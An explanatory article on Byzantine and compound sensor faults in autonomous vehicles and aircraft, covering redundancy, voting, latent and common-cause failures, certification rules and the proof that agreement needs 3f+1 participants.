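# Byzantine and compound sensor failures in autonomous systems, and why combined faults are harder than single faults

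## Silent, wrong and inconsistent sensors, and what makes a failure compound

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a spacecraft, chooses its own actions based on what its sensors measure. A sensor may stop transmitting, which a computer expecting its data can detect within a fraction of a second. It may also keep transmitting wrong values that look normal. Engineers protect against both failures with redundancy, installing several sensors and computers and comparing their outputs.

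Byzantine faults and compound failures can both weaken the protection that redundancy provides. A Byzantine fault, in the original sense of the term, shows different symptoms to different observers, so healthy computers end up with conflicting records of the same signal. A compound failure is two or more faults present in the same period. A system that passes every single-fault test can still fail when two faults occur together, because one may use up the redundancy needed to handle the other.

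### From readings to action

The sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. On a car they are mostly cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fusion software combines their readings into one estimate, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A planner uses the estimate to choose a course of action and sends commands to the brakes, motors or control surfaces. A monitor checks whether the inputs and outputs are still credible. If they are not, a fallback takes over, for instance by braking to a stop or handing control to a person.

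Some designs put intermediate steps between full autonomy and fallback. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a drone whose software scores how trustworthy its sensors are, grants one of four levels of authority based on that score, and starts a fixed recovery routine when the degradation is severe. Rules that decide during operation how much a machine may do on its own are called runtime governance. Here they depend on the trust score, which is only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise bad input.

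*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides terms for following a defect along this chain. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. If a lidar's laser loses power, that is the fault. Weak echoes then drop out of the lidar's internal data, which is the error. The lidar fails when it transmits a scan with no trace of a dark truck. That failure is an external fault for the fusion software, where the chain starts again.

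Definitions of "fault" vary. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions of the vehicle's own electrical and electronic systems, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers performance limits such as a camera's weakness in fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses "fault" for both because both corrupt the output. The broad usage is more practical for analyzing redundancy, since the fusion software receives the same bad data whether the lens is scratched or the air is foggy.

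### Five ways for a reading to go bad

A car is approaching a stopped truck at 25 metres per second. Its sensors can fail in five ways, each harder to handle than the last.

Silence is the easiest sensor failure to handle. When a dead lidar sends nothing, a timer in the receiving computer runs out and the fusion software carries on without it. A fail-silent sensor delivers either correct readings or none. Engineers like to assume this behaviour, but a device may fail in other ways. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), a paper about building processors that stop cleanly, states that real processors do not satisfy the property of halting on failure. It adds that, when timers are used to detect a halt, two processors may disagree about whether a third has halted unless the processors' clocks run in step.

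Sensor data can also arrive late. If a camera frame is 200 milliseconds old on arrival, the car has travelled 5 metres since the exposure, and the truck is 5 metres closer than the picture shows. A correct time stamp reveals the delay, but a camera that freezes and repeats its last picture with fresh time stamps passes the check. Avižienis and colleagues class this unchanging output as a halt and treat silence as a special case of it, but the computer downstream still receives frames from a frozen camera and receives none through a dead cable.

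Obviously invalid data is a reading that cannot be true, such as a range of minus 3 metres, and a limit check catches it. Once the receiver discards a stale frame or an impossible number, the effect is the same as if the sensor had gone silent, so a design that can handle missing data can also handle these faults.

That reduction doesn't work for a plausible-value fault, in which a reading is wrong but within the valid range, and every computer receives the same value. For example, a lidar's calibration can shift as the unit warms up, an effect that Possenti and colleagues report from studies of both lidar and radar. With the truck at 40 metres, the lidar might give readings of 44, 48 and then 55 metres. Each reading arrives on time and is close to the one before, so the computer can't tell from the reading alone that it is wrong. It has to compare the reading with another sensor or with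 a physical model of how the distance should be changing. Radar can produce a similar fault when a signal takes an indirect path and creates a ghost target where there is no object.

The hardest case is the Byzantine fault in the strict sense, where healthy computers receive different values from the same sensor. This can happen because a digital signal travels as a voltage, which each receiver compares with a threshold, and no two receivers have exactly the same threshold. If a damaged transmitter produces a voltage near these thresholds, one computer can read it as 1 and another as 0.

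NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes such a case on the space shuttle. A diode cracked in a unit that passed data to the shuttle's four main computers, making some bits on the data bus smaller than normal. The smallest bit a receiver could register depended on its manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. One computer, apparently the one with the least sensitive receiver, missed bits that the others still recorded. As the crack widened, a second computer missed them too, and eventually all four disagreed with one another, although none of them was faulty.

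Timing can produce the same effect. Researchers fired heavy ions at the controller chips of TTP/C, a data bus designed for cars with electronic steering and braking. In some runs the radiation corrupted a chip's time registers, and the chip began to transmit slightly too early or too late. Chips with slightly fast clocks accepted an early message and chips with slower clocks rejected it, which split the network into two groups that no longer communicated. Late data can therefore become a Byzantine fault when a message arrives so near the edge of its time slot that only some chips reject it, whereas all of them would reject a message far outside the slot.

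### Two meanings of "Byzantine"

Part of the literature reserves the word "Byzantine" for this kind of inconsistency. Avižienis and colleagues apply it to failures that some or all users perceive differently. Blanton (2026) gives the textbook example in *Byzantine Agreement*, university lecture notes in which one process sends 0 to a second process, 1 to a third, and nothing to a fourth. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2004), in *The real Byzantine Generals*, examined the problem in terms of electrical signals. They wanted to dispel a common belief that the problem is a myth, which they suspected came from all the talk of generals.

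Work on sensor networks and robots mostly uses "Byzantine" in a broader sense, in which a Byzantine sensor is any sensor that reports believable wrong data, whether or not different observers receive different values. For example, the 2025 thesis *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* uses "Byzantines" for sensors that send false yes-or-no decisions to a single fusion centre. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) describes "Byzantine rovers" that can generate coherent but false accounts of where they have been.

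One sensor wired to one computer cannot be Byzantine in the strict sense, because the definition compares what two observers received. If a truck is 40 metres away and the lidar reports 55, the computer has one wrong number and no other record that conflicts with it. Avižienis and colleagues therefore consider consistency only for systems with two or more users. A second computer makes inconsistency possible, but if both computers decode 55, the fault is still an ordinary plausible-value fault.

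Wrong sensors and inconsistent sensors need different remedies. Byzantine agreement protocols make all healthy computers settle on the same value, but they don't ensure that the value is true. If a faulty sensor sends every computer the same wrong reading of 55 metres, the protocol leaves it uncorrected. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) treats accuracy and consensus as separate objectives and derives an inherent trade-off between them.

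The two problems also have different thresholds, so applying one problem's number to the other leads to the wrong amount of hardware. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* proves that agreement by unsigned messages requires more than two-thirds of the participants to be sound, which is why tolerating one inconsistent source takes four computers rather than three. The condition is milder for sensors that report to one fusion centre. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites a result that the probability of a wrong detection can still fall exponentially if and only if fewer than half of the sensors are Byzantine.

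A system described as "Byzantine fault-tolerant" may not protect against a faulty sensor, such as a drifting lidar. *GEOSHIELD* (Cai and Phan, 2025) presents a method for railway control and power grids that tolerates Byzantine faults in computers, meaning that a faulty node may behave arbitrarily, but it assumes that the sensors are correct. The method needs this assumption because its replicas detect a fault by repeating a calculation and comparing results, and replicas that start from the same wrong reading will agree on the same wrong answer.

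The looser usage is still defensible, because "Byzantine" can refer either to a symptom, that observers disagree, or to a worst-case assumption, that the faulty part may do anything. Under the worst-case assumption, a plausible wrong value is one of the permitted behaviours, and a troublesome one, because no check on the individual reading exposes it. Several such sensors may also support one another. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* considers sensors that know the correct message and coordinate their reports to mislead the fusion centre. Rejecting outliers one at a time may achieve little when the false reports agree, which is why *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* assigns credibility to whole rovers instead of single measurements.

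These faults can occur without an attacker, as the shuttle's cracked diode shows. In an earlier shuttle incident, a laboratory technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data bus. The reflected signal formed a standing wave, and the computers split two against two depending on where along the wave they connected. For drones, *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025) argues that blocked views and worn sensors can imitate an attack or hide one. A defence that expels any drone whose report differs from the others would expel a healthy drone because a building blocked its view.

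Redundant computers can disagree about which sensor to exclude even when no part is broken. Many flight systems feed three sensor signals into a mid-value selector, which passes on the middle one. A common refinement blocks any input that is too far from the last selected value. NASA describes how this logic can produce a disagreement when several computers each run their own copy and sample the signals at slightly different instants. Suppose the limit is 10 units, the outer signals are at 91 and 109, and the middle one varies between 98 and 102. A computer that samples the middle signal at 102 blocks the lower input, which is 11 units away, while one that samples it at 98 blocks the upper input for the same reason. Both computers have followed their rules but now exclude different sensors, and NASA expects a two-way split of this kind to persist.

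### What makes a failure compound

Avižienis and colleagues use the term "multiple faults" for two or more single faults, whether concurrent, overlapping or sequential, whose effects are present in the system at the same time. These cases differ in whether the faults are of the same type, share a cause, or begin together.

Combined faults can be of the same type, as when two lidars go dead, or mixed, as when a radar goes silent while a lidar drifts. Mixed faults cause trouble because each protection assumes a particular type of fault. In the earlier example of the truck at 40 metres, suppose the car has a lidar, a radar and a camera all measuring the distance. If only the radar goes silent, the lidar and the camera still agree on 40 metres. If only the lidar drifts, to 55 metres, the radar and the camera outvote it. The car survives either fault alone. With both faults present, the computer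 has 55 from the lidar, 40 from the camera and nothing from the radar. It can detect that something is wrong, but it can't tell from the two readings which one to discard.

In Cai and Phan's account, the 2011 train collision at Wenzhou in China, which killed forty people, combined missing information with a wrong output. Lightning knocked out communication on one train, so the control centre lacked that train's updated status, and a faulty control unit authorised a second train to enter the occupied track.

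If a radar connector corrodes in the same week that a lidar overheats, the two faults are independent and coincide by chance. Ice that blocks all of an aircraft's airspeed probes is a common-cause fault, in which one condition makes several sensors fail together. Apart from how often they occur, common-cause faults are dangerous because they can defeat voting between sensors. Avižienis and colleagues observe that related faults generally cause similar errors, which the detection mechanism cannot tell apart. If one cause pushes both the lidar and the radar to 55 metres while a third sensor correctly reads 40, the voter rejects the only correct reading, so redundancy does harm. A shared cause can also produce dissimilar symptoms. Fog, for example, may thin out a lidar's returns while the camera goes on delivering complete but empty-looking pictures.

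Ice on three probes is one fault if a tester counts events, and three if the tester counts affected sensors. The sensor count is the relevant one for judging what redundancy can withstand, because the voter has lost three inputs.

Timing is the easiest of the three to overlook. Faults can be simultaneous, as when a voltage dip upsets two sensors at once, or sequential. When they are sequential, their order can determine whether the computer has a usable answer. In the earlier example of the drifting lidar and the silent radar, if the lidar drifts first, it disagrees with the radar and the camera, so the computer excludes it. When the radar later falls silent, the computer still has the camera, which is correct. If the radar falls silent first and the lidar then drifts, the computer has two conflicting readings, 55 and 40, and no way to choose between them.

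A latent fault is an unnoticed first fault in a sequence. If a car consults its backup radar only when the main radar fails, the backup could have died last month without anyone noticing. The next fault would then occur in a system with less protection than its designers intended.

The number of possible failures grows quickly when faults combine. Three sensors with five failure types each give 15 single faults. For two faults on different sensors, there are 3 pairs of sensors, 25 combinations of types and 3 possible timings (together, or either one first), which makes 225 cases, without counting different causes. A single-fault test, in which exactly one fault is present, samples only from the 15. Readers of compound-test reports also need to check which combinations were tested. Oktenli's evaluation includes "compound failures" as one of five simulated scenarios, and the taxonomy by Possenti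 and colleagues sorts other faults by origin but groups combinations under the single heading "synergistic".

### Masking, detection and isolation

Masking means producing a correct output despite a fault, usually by outvoting the faulty source. Detection means establishing that something is wrong, and isolation means identifying which sensor is at fault. If two sensors measure the same distance as 40 and 55 metres, a computer can detect a fault but cannot isolate it. A third reading of 41 isolates the 55 as faulty, provided no more than one sensor is wrong.

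A system can mask a fault without isolating the faulty sensor. A mid-value selector given 40, 41 and 55 outputs 41, whether or not any software records that the 55 was suspicious. Possenti and colleagues note that modern fusion methods can likewise hide a sensor's degradation without identifying the sensor. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking conceals a progressive and possibly fatal loss of redundancy, so practical designs generally combine it with error detection. The order of faults described above, lidar first and radar second, is favourable only if the computer has actually excluded the lidar. If it has merely outvoted the lidar each time, the 55 becomes a candidate again when the radar goes silent. Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, use redundant sensors both to obtain an estimate with bounded error and to detect and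 isolate the sensors under attack.

One widespread design, which NASA discusses, replaces a bad sensor's blocked input with the midpoint of the valid range. Whether the design then survives a second fault depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the range runs from −10 to +10 volts, the true value is 4, and the selector has already replaced one failed input with 0. If a second input fails high, at 7, the selector receives 0, 4 and 7 and correctly passes on the middle value, 4. If it fails low, at 1, the selector receives 0, 1 and 4 and passes on 1, which is wrong.

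What a monitor must do depends on what the system has to do after a fault. If a warehouse robot can stop safely by cutting its motors, its monitor only has to detect the fault, not identify the faulty sensor. A system that must keep operating needs the fault masked or isolated, because it still needs a value to act on. This applies to an aircraft in flight and, for some seconds, to a car on a motorway, which needs working sensors to steer to the hard shoulder.

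According to Cai and Phan, masking f faulty computers takes 3f + 1 replicas in networks where messages can be delayed arbitrarily, while detecting them takes f + 1. For one fault, that is four replicas versus two, although their recovery procedure needs 2f + 1 computers in each region overall. Detection and recovery can replace masking in systems such as a building's heating or a power grid, which change slowly enough to tolerate a short period of wrong commands, provided that the system resumes correct operation or enters a safe mode in time. They give 500 milliseconds as an example of a tolerable delay for building control.

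The basic guarantee is that the system will be safe within the recovery time if no further fault occurs in the meantime. Another fault restarts the clock, so the bound for F faults in succession is F times the recovery time. With a recovery time of 500 milliseconds, three well-spaced faults each leave the system unsafe for at most half a second, but three in close succession could keep it unsafe for a second and a half.

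## 1970–2018: why safety rules came to consider faults one at a time

A safety guarantee that holds only until a second fault occurs is useful if second faults are rare. Aviation regulators have relied on that rarity for decades, and the main safety standard for cars takes much the same approach, though both also consider combinations of faults. An airliner must survive any single fault, however unlikely, but its manufacturer may disregard a combination of faults by showing that it is improbable enough. Engineers usually do this by multiplying the probabilities of the individual faults, which is correct only if the faults are independent.

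### The rule for airliners

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, civil aircraft before the 1950s had simple, self-contained systems, and the failure of one seldom affected another. The electrical system was an exception, because several systems needed for safe flight drew power from it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how engineers in the early years evaluated systems against specific requirements, such as a "single fault" criterion. Designers then added more functions whose loss would be catastrophic, and the systems became more complex and interdependent.

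The main US rule on such failures, section 25.1309 of the standards for large aircraft, dates from 1970. Under the version that applied from 2007 until 2024, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable". Manufacturers had to demonstrate this by analysis, with tests where necessary, and the analysis had to consider "the probability of multiple failures and undetected failures". That version does not contain the phrase "single failure".

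The single-failure requirement came from guidance that was not mandatory, and a manufacturer could propose other ways to comply. In *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an earlier edition of the circular, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that any single element, component or connection would fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure. The aircraft still had to be able to fly on and land safely. Manufacturers also had to assume further failures in the same flight, detected or latent, unless their combination with the first was extremely improbable.

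The European counterpart has the requirement in its main text. *CS-25 Amendment 24*, issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2020, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and also not result from a single failure. The US rule gained equivalent wording only in 2024.

The rule against single catastrophic failures is separate from the limit on their probability. If one valve's failure would bring down the aircraft, the design is normally unacceptable even if an engineer calculates that the valve fails once in a trillion hours. In 1988 the FAA allowed exceptions only where any knowledgeable person would agree that the failure would not occur, and a long service record without the failure was never enough evidence.

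### One in a billion flight hours

"Extremely improbable" conventionally means an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The FAA traces the figure to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde. The regulator assumed about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures combined. To avoid adding up every hazard, the regulator assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

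The FAA adopted numerical values in 1982. It does not treat them as accident-rate goals, and it does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

Nobody can confirm such a figure by running the whole system and waiting, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. But engineers can measure the failure rate of a single part. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours on average, a hundred of them running together will produce about one failure every six weeks. If two such parts fail independently, the probability that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers can therefore calculate rates too low to observe by multiplying the measured rates of individual parts.

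### The case for one fault at a time

Besides multiplying probabilities, the approach relies on design principles that the FAA listed in 1988, advising that using only one of them is seldom adequate. Isolation keeps one part's failure from causing another's, and reliable parts make several independent failures in one flight unlikely. Warnings alert the crew to failures, and parts that mechanics can check don't stay broken for long. If all of this works, a fault stays in one unit and people learn of it quickly, so a second fault has only a few hours to occur.

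Testing every combination would also be impractical. A system with 1,000 possible faults has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At one test a minute, testing the single faults would take 17 hours, and testing the triples would take more than 300 years. Engineers would learn little from many of those tests. For example, if one fault disables a reading light and another disables a coffee maker, the two together have the same effects as they do separately.

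A strict single-fault rule also prevents a manufacturer from using an optimistic estimate of a part's reliability to dismiss that part's failure, though the manufacturer can still use the estimate to dismiss a combination of failures.

The approach has a good safety record in service, and the FAA has kept the Concorde-era values because it considers that record acceptable. But engineering judgement, trained pilots and regular maintenance also contributed to the record, so it doesn't establish that the multiplied probabilities were accurate. A driverless car or a small drone may have neither the pilots nor the maintenance.

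### One calculation with three assumptions

Suppose a vehicle has two sensors for the same quantity, and each fails at an illustrative rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the failures are independent and the vehicle detects each one immediately, the probability that both sensors fail in a given hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both sensors, such as a faulty power supply, shared failures occur at 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is 500 times the rate at which both would fail independently.

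A latent fault gives the same result without any shared cause. Suppose again that the sensors fail independently, but that one is a backup that mechanics check every 1,000 hours, and its faults go unnoticed between checks. The chance that it fails between two checks is about 0.1. Such a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the probability that the backup has already failed at a random moment is about 0.05. The main sensor fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the vehicle loses both sensors at a rate of 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

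A third sensor with the same failure rate, whose faults the vehicle notices at once, helps in some of these cases and not in others:

| Assumption | Rate of losing both of two sensors, per hour | Rate of losing all of three sensors, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults, noticed at once | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| 5% of failures disable every sensor | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One sensor's faults hidden for up to 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

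Adding copies of a sensor does not protect against a cause that disables all of them, so designers need separate power supplies, separate locations or different measuring principles. More frequent checks reduce the risk from latent faults. Checking every 10 hours instead of every 1,000 cuts the two-sensor failure rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

The numbers also hold only if a failed sensor goes silent. If it reports a plausible but wrong value, the first fault alone may endanger the vehicle.

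A fleet average can understate the danger of a latent fault. Suppose one aircraft in a thousand has an undetected failure, and a second failure, which would then be catastrophic, occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The average risk of catastrophe across the fleet is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But an aircraft with the undetected failure faces a risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the average.

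The FAA's 1988 circular describes recurring checks that limit how long a significant latent failure can go unnoticed. These checks were industry practice, but the regulations did not require them. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges that the FAA's earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophic accident. The FAA then limited such combinations, as Europe had in 2020.

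### Putting a number on shared causes

The 5% in the example is a beta factor. In the beta-factor model, a sensor's total failure rate λ has two parts. The shared part, βλ, disables all the redundant sensors together, and the independent part, (1 − β)λ, affects one sensor at a time. For two sensors, the probability of losing both in a given hour is roughly

βλ + [(1 − β)λ]².

With λ = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹, so almost all of the risk comes from shared failures. The two terms are equal only when β is about 10⁻⁴, or one shared failure in every 10,000. Halving the independent failure rate while leaving the shared causes alone barely changes the result.

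Engineers can estimate β by counting failures in service. If a record of many two-sensor systems contains n₁ failures of one sensor and n₂ events that disabled both, β is about 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂). With 38 single failures and one double event, that gives 5%.

The estimate is unreliable because it depends on very few events. If one double event is expected, there will be none about 37% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. About 8% of the time there will be three or more, and the estimate will be 14% or higher. Analysts also have to decide which failures shared a cause. If two sensors corrode a week apart in the same damp compartment, one analyst may record a common-cause fault and another two independent ones.

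New designs have no service record, so engineers often use a checklist instead. The one in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 awards points for measures such as physical separation and different technologies. The score determines β, which is usually between 1% and 10% for sensors. This makes the judgement consistent, but the values come from experience with other equipment, so a β from pressure sensors in a chemical plant may not suit two cameras behind the same windscreen.

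The model also oversimplifies shared causes. In its basic form, every shared event disables every sensor, whereas a real voltage dip might disrupt only two out of three. β is also constant, although the chance that ice blocks several airspeed probes depends on the weather.

Aviation guidance focuses more on finding shared causes than on quantifying them. In 1988 the FAA listed examples including localised fires, leaking fluids, loss of power, faulty parts, human error and adverse environmental conditions. Its 2024 circular warns that the independence assumed in a calculation may not exist in practice, and describes three kinds of study to check it. These cover equipment installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and lightning, and common errors in design, manufacture and maintenance.

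What counts as one failure is still somewhat unclear. When the FAA drafted its new definitions, Canada's regulator pointed out that they seemed to conflict, because the definition of a single failure covered common causes but external events did not count as failures. The definitions left it unclear whether ice on three probes was a failure at all.

### Road vehicles and ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, appeared in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the most demanding. Two of its metrics concern the share of hardware failures that the design leaves uncovered.

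The single-point fault metric concerns faults that can violate a safety goal on their own. These include the residual part of a fault that a protective mechanism only partly covers. The metric is

1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults ÷ total failure rate).

The latent-fault metric takes the remaining failures and asks what share of them would stay hidden from both the car's diagnostics and its driver:

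1 − (rate of latent faults ÷ rate of all failures that are not single-point or residual).

For ASIL D, the targets usually quoted are at least 99% and 90%. Suppose the safety-related hardware has a total failure rate of 1,000 failures per billion hours. At most 10 of those failures may be single-point or residual. If the design uses that whole allowance, 990 remain, and at most 99 of them may be latent.

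ISO 26262 covers pairs of faults through its treatment of latent faults, since a latent fault matters only because a second fault may follow. Combinations of three or more faults count as safe unless the design's safety concept shows that they are relevant. This is reasonable for independent hardware faults. In the earlier example, adding a third sensor reduced the probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹². It made no difference when the sensors shared a cause of failure, so the assumption depends on evidence that the faults are independent. The standard therefore requires a separate analysis of dependent failures, and a design can meet both percentages while a shared cause remains.

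### Sensors that work as designed

A camera facing a low sun may fail to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The camera is not broken, and a replacement would have the same problem. The ISO 26262 metrics exclude this case because they count only hardware failures.

The case falls under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or heavy rain, that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They then improve the function, restrict where the car may drive, or gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has yet thought of, which a list of component failure rates does not cover.

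Combined faults can fail to fit fully within either standard. Possenti and colleagues match hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448, and note that their "synergistic" faults often involve both. For example, a lidar whose laser has weakened with age may still work well on a clear day but, in fog, miss a truck that a new lidar could detect. An engineer who studied the ageing and the fog separately could find each tolerable.

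Weather can also make it wrong to multiply the sensors' miss rates, even without a common breakdown. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a car meets fog in 2% of its encounters with stopped trucks. In fog the camera and the lidar each miss one truck in ten, and in clear air one in 10,000. Each sensor misses about 0.2% of trucks on average, so an engineer who multiplies the averages will expect both to miss about 4 trucks in a million. But even if their misses are independent within the fog, both will miss 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 200 in a million, which is 45 times as many. Each average is correct, but multiplying them ignores that fog raises both miss rates at the same time.

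### A recent model of self-driving hardware

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) includes common-cause failures in its comparison of four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. One design has three complete computing channels and a vote between them. The other three each have a main driving system, a monitor that checks whether it is behaving safely, and a fallback that can stop the car.

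The researchers gave every complex subsystem a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and every simple one, such as a voter, 10⁻⁶. As in the beta-factor model, they divided the complex subsystems' failures into independent and shared parts, setting the shared part at 5%, 12.5% or 20%. A shared event could disable two or more subsystems. A failed subsystem either went silent or became "erratic", meaning it produced unsafe output.

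When shared failures made up a larger part of each channel's failure rate, λ, the cars' mean time to failure generally rose, and the long-run division between safe stops and unsafe endings hardly changed. The mean time rose because one shared event replaces several separate ones. With three channels and a 5% shared part, failure events of either kind occur at a rate of 3 × 0.95λ + 0.05λ = 2.9λ. With a 20% shared part, the rate is 2.6λ. The first failure therefore comes later on average, but it is more likely to disable several channels.

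This is weak evidence that shared causes are harmless. Mean time to failure measures the time until operation ends, whether in a controlled stop or a crash. The model also has no repairs, and Drago and colleagues follow the cars for up to 35,000 hours before considering the long-run limit. By 35,000 hours, each channel has about a 30% chance of having failed, so independent double failures are common. With regular checks and repairs, they would be much rarer, and shared causes would account for more of the risk. The researchers call their parameter values preliminary estimates, and the model does not explicitly include delays in diagnosing a fault.

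The three-channel design keeps driving after it loses a channel, so it has a long working life when healthy channels rarely disagree. If two channels go silent and the third then becomes erratic, the voters accept its unsafe command because they have nothing to compare it with. Two erratic channels that agree can also outvote a healthy one. In the comparison, raising the share of erratic failures from 10% to 50% made unsafe endings more common mainly in the designs that let failures accumulate, and had little effect on those that try to stop at the first failure.

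The researchers recognise that complex subsystems can behave inconsistently, but their model of the voting design classes every channel failure as either silent or erratic. It has no separate category for a channel that sends different commands to the first and second voters.

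## 1978–1993: why three computers cannot outvote one inconsistent source

A channel that sends different commands to different voters has a Byzantine fault in the strict sense. Engineers at the research institute SRI encountered this problem in the 1970s while designing SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), a flight-control computer that Wensley, Lamport and colleagues describe in *SIFT* (1978). They found that three computers cannot always agree on a value if one is faulty, but four can. Later researchers calculated how many computers are needed to tolerate a mixture of Byzantine and simpler faults.

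### Three clocks on SIFT

NASA asked SRI in 1973 to build SIFT, an experimental computer for an aircraft's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. If a computer failed on the airliners of the time, the crew could take over its job or do without it. But NASA was also studying fuel-saving aircraft with much smaller stability margins, which would depend on computers to fly safely. SIFT's target was a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour over a ten-hour flight. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, so the designers set out to prove the computer's reliability mathematically.

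SIFT ran each critical task on several processors. A processor could read the others' memories but write only to its own, so a faulty processor could not overwrite another's data. Before repeating a task, a processor usually read three copies of the earlier results and used the value that at least two copies shared. The designers made no assumptions about how a processor might fail. Earlier research had concentrated on single lines stuck at 0 or 1, but the designers thought this poorly described faults in the complex chips of 1978.

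For the voting to work, the processors' clocks had to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another. Clocks drift, so the processors had to reset them periodically. In the traditional method, each of three clocks reads the other two and adopts the median. If one clock is wrong, the median is either a healthy clock's value or a value between two healthy ones, so the method looks safe.

That argument assumes that both healthy clocks receive the same value from the faulty one. Suppose clock A ticks 10 microseconds before clock B. The faulty clock C sends a degraded pulse, which A registers 5 microseconds before its own tick and B registers 5 microseconds after its own. A records the order C, A, B, while B records A, B, C. Each clock's own value is in the middle, so neither makes a correction. If C keeps doing this, A and B drift apart until the system fails, even though both are healthy and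 follow the procedure.

Wensley and colleagues conceded that such behaviour may seem unrealistically malicious. They took it seriously because they could not calculate its probability, and so could not show that it was rare enough to meet a target of 10⁻⁹. They reported a proof that no procedure can keep three clocks synchronised if the faulty one may behave arbitrarily. The result also applies to other devices that accumulate small errors, such as inertial navigation systems. They had a procedure for four clocks that tolerates one faulty clock.

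### What the computers have to agree on

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, extended the problem from clocks to any value that one processor holds, such as a sensor reading. They required all healthy processors to end up with the same list, containing one value for each processor. The entry for a healthy processor must be the value it holds, but the entry for a faulty processor can be anything. The processors do not have to work out which of them is faulty.

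Once the lists match, every processor can apply the same calculation, such as a median, and get the same result. Exchanging samples before selecting sensors would also prevent the split described earlier, in which computers sampled a changing signal at slightly different instants and excluded different sensors.

Pease and colleagues proved that participants exchanging ordinary, unsigned messages can reach agreement despite f faulty participants if and only if there are at least 3f + 1 participants in total. That means four for one fault and seven for two. In a note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Leslie Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault.

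The same three researchers restated the problem in 1982, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, as a general sending an order to his lieutenants. Lamport believed that a story would attract attention. He changed his original title, "The Albanian Generals Problem", after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might object. The version with generals is easier to follow because it has a single source. Running it once with each processor as the source produces the full list.

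### Why three participants are not enough

Suppose a sensor unit S measures the distance to a truck and sends the reading to computers A and B, which can compare what they received. Any one of the three may be faulty.

A receives 40 metres from S, and B reports that it received 55. If S is healthy and B is faulty, A must use 40, because healthy computers have to accept a healthy source's value. But A would receive the same messages if B were healthy and a faulty S had sent 40 to A and 55 to B, so it has to use 40 in that case too.

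B is in the same position. It receives 55 from S, but A reports 40. S may be healthy and A faulty, so B has to use 55. If S is the faulty one, A uses 40 while B uses 55, and two healthy computers disagree.

Pease and colleagues proved that the problem remains unsolvable even with an unlimited number of messages. If A asks B to confirm its report, B can answer "55" whether it is healthy or faulty.

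The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let six computers tolerate two faults. Three computers could then run it by each simulating two of the six. A fault in one real computer would corrupt only two simulated ones, which the procedure tolerates, so the three could reach agreement despite one fault. Since that is impossible, the procedure for six cannot exist.

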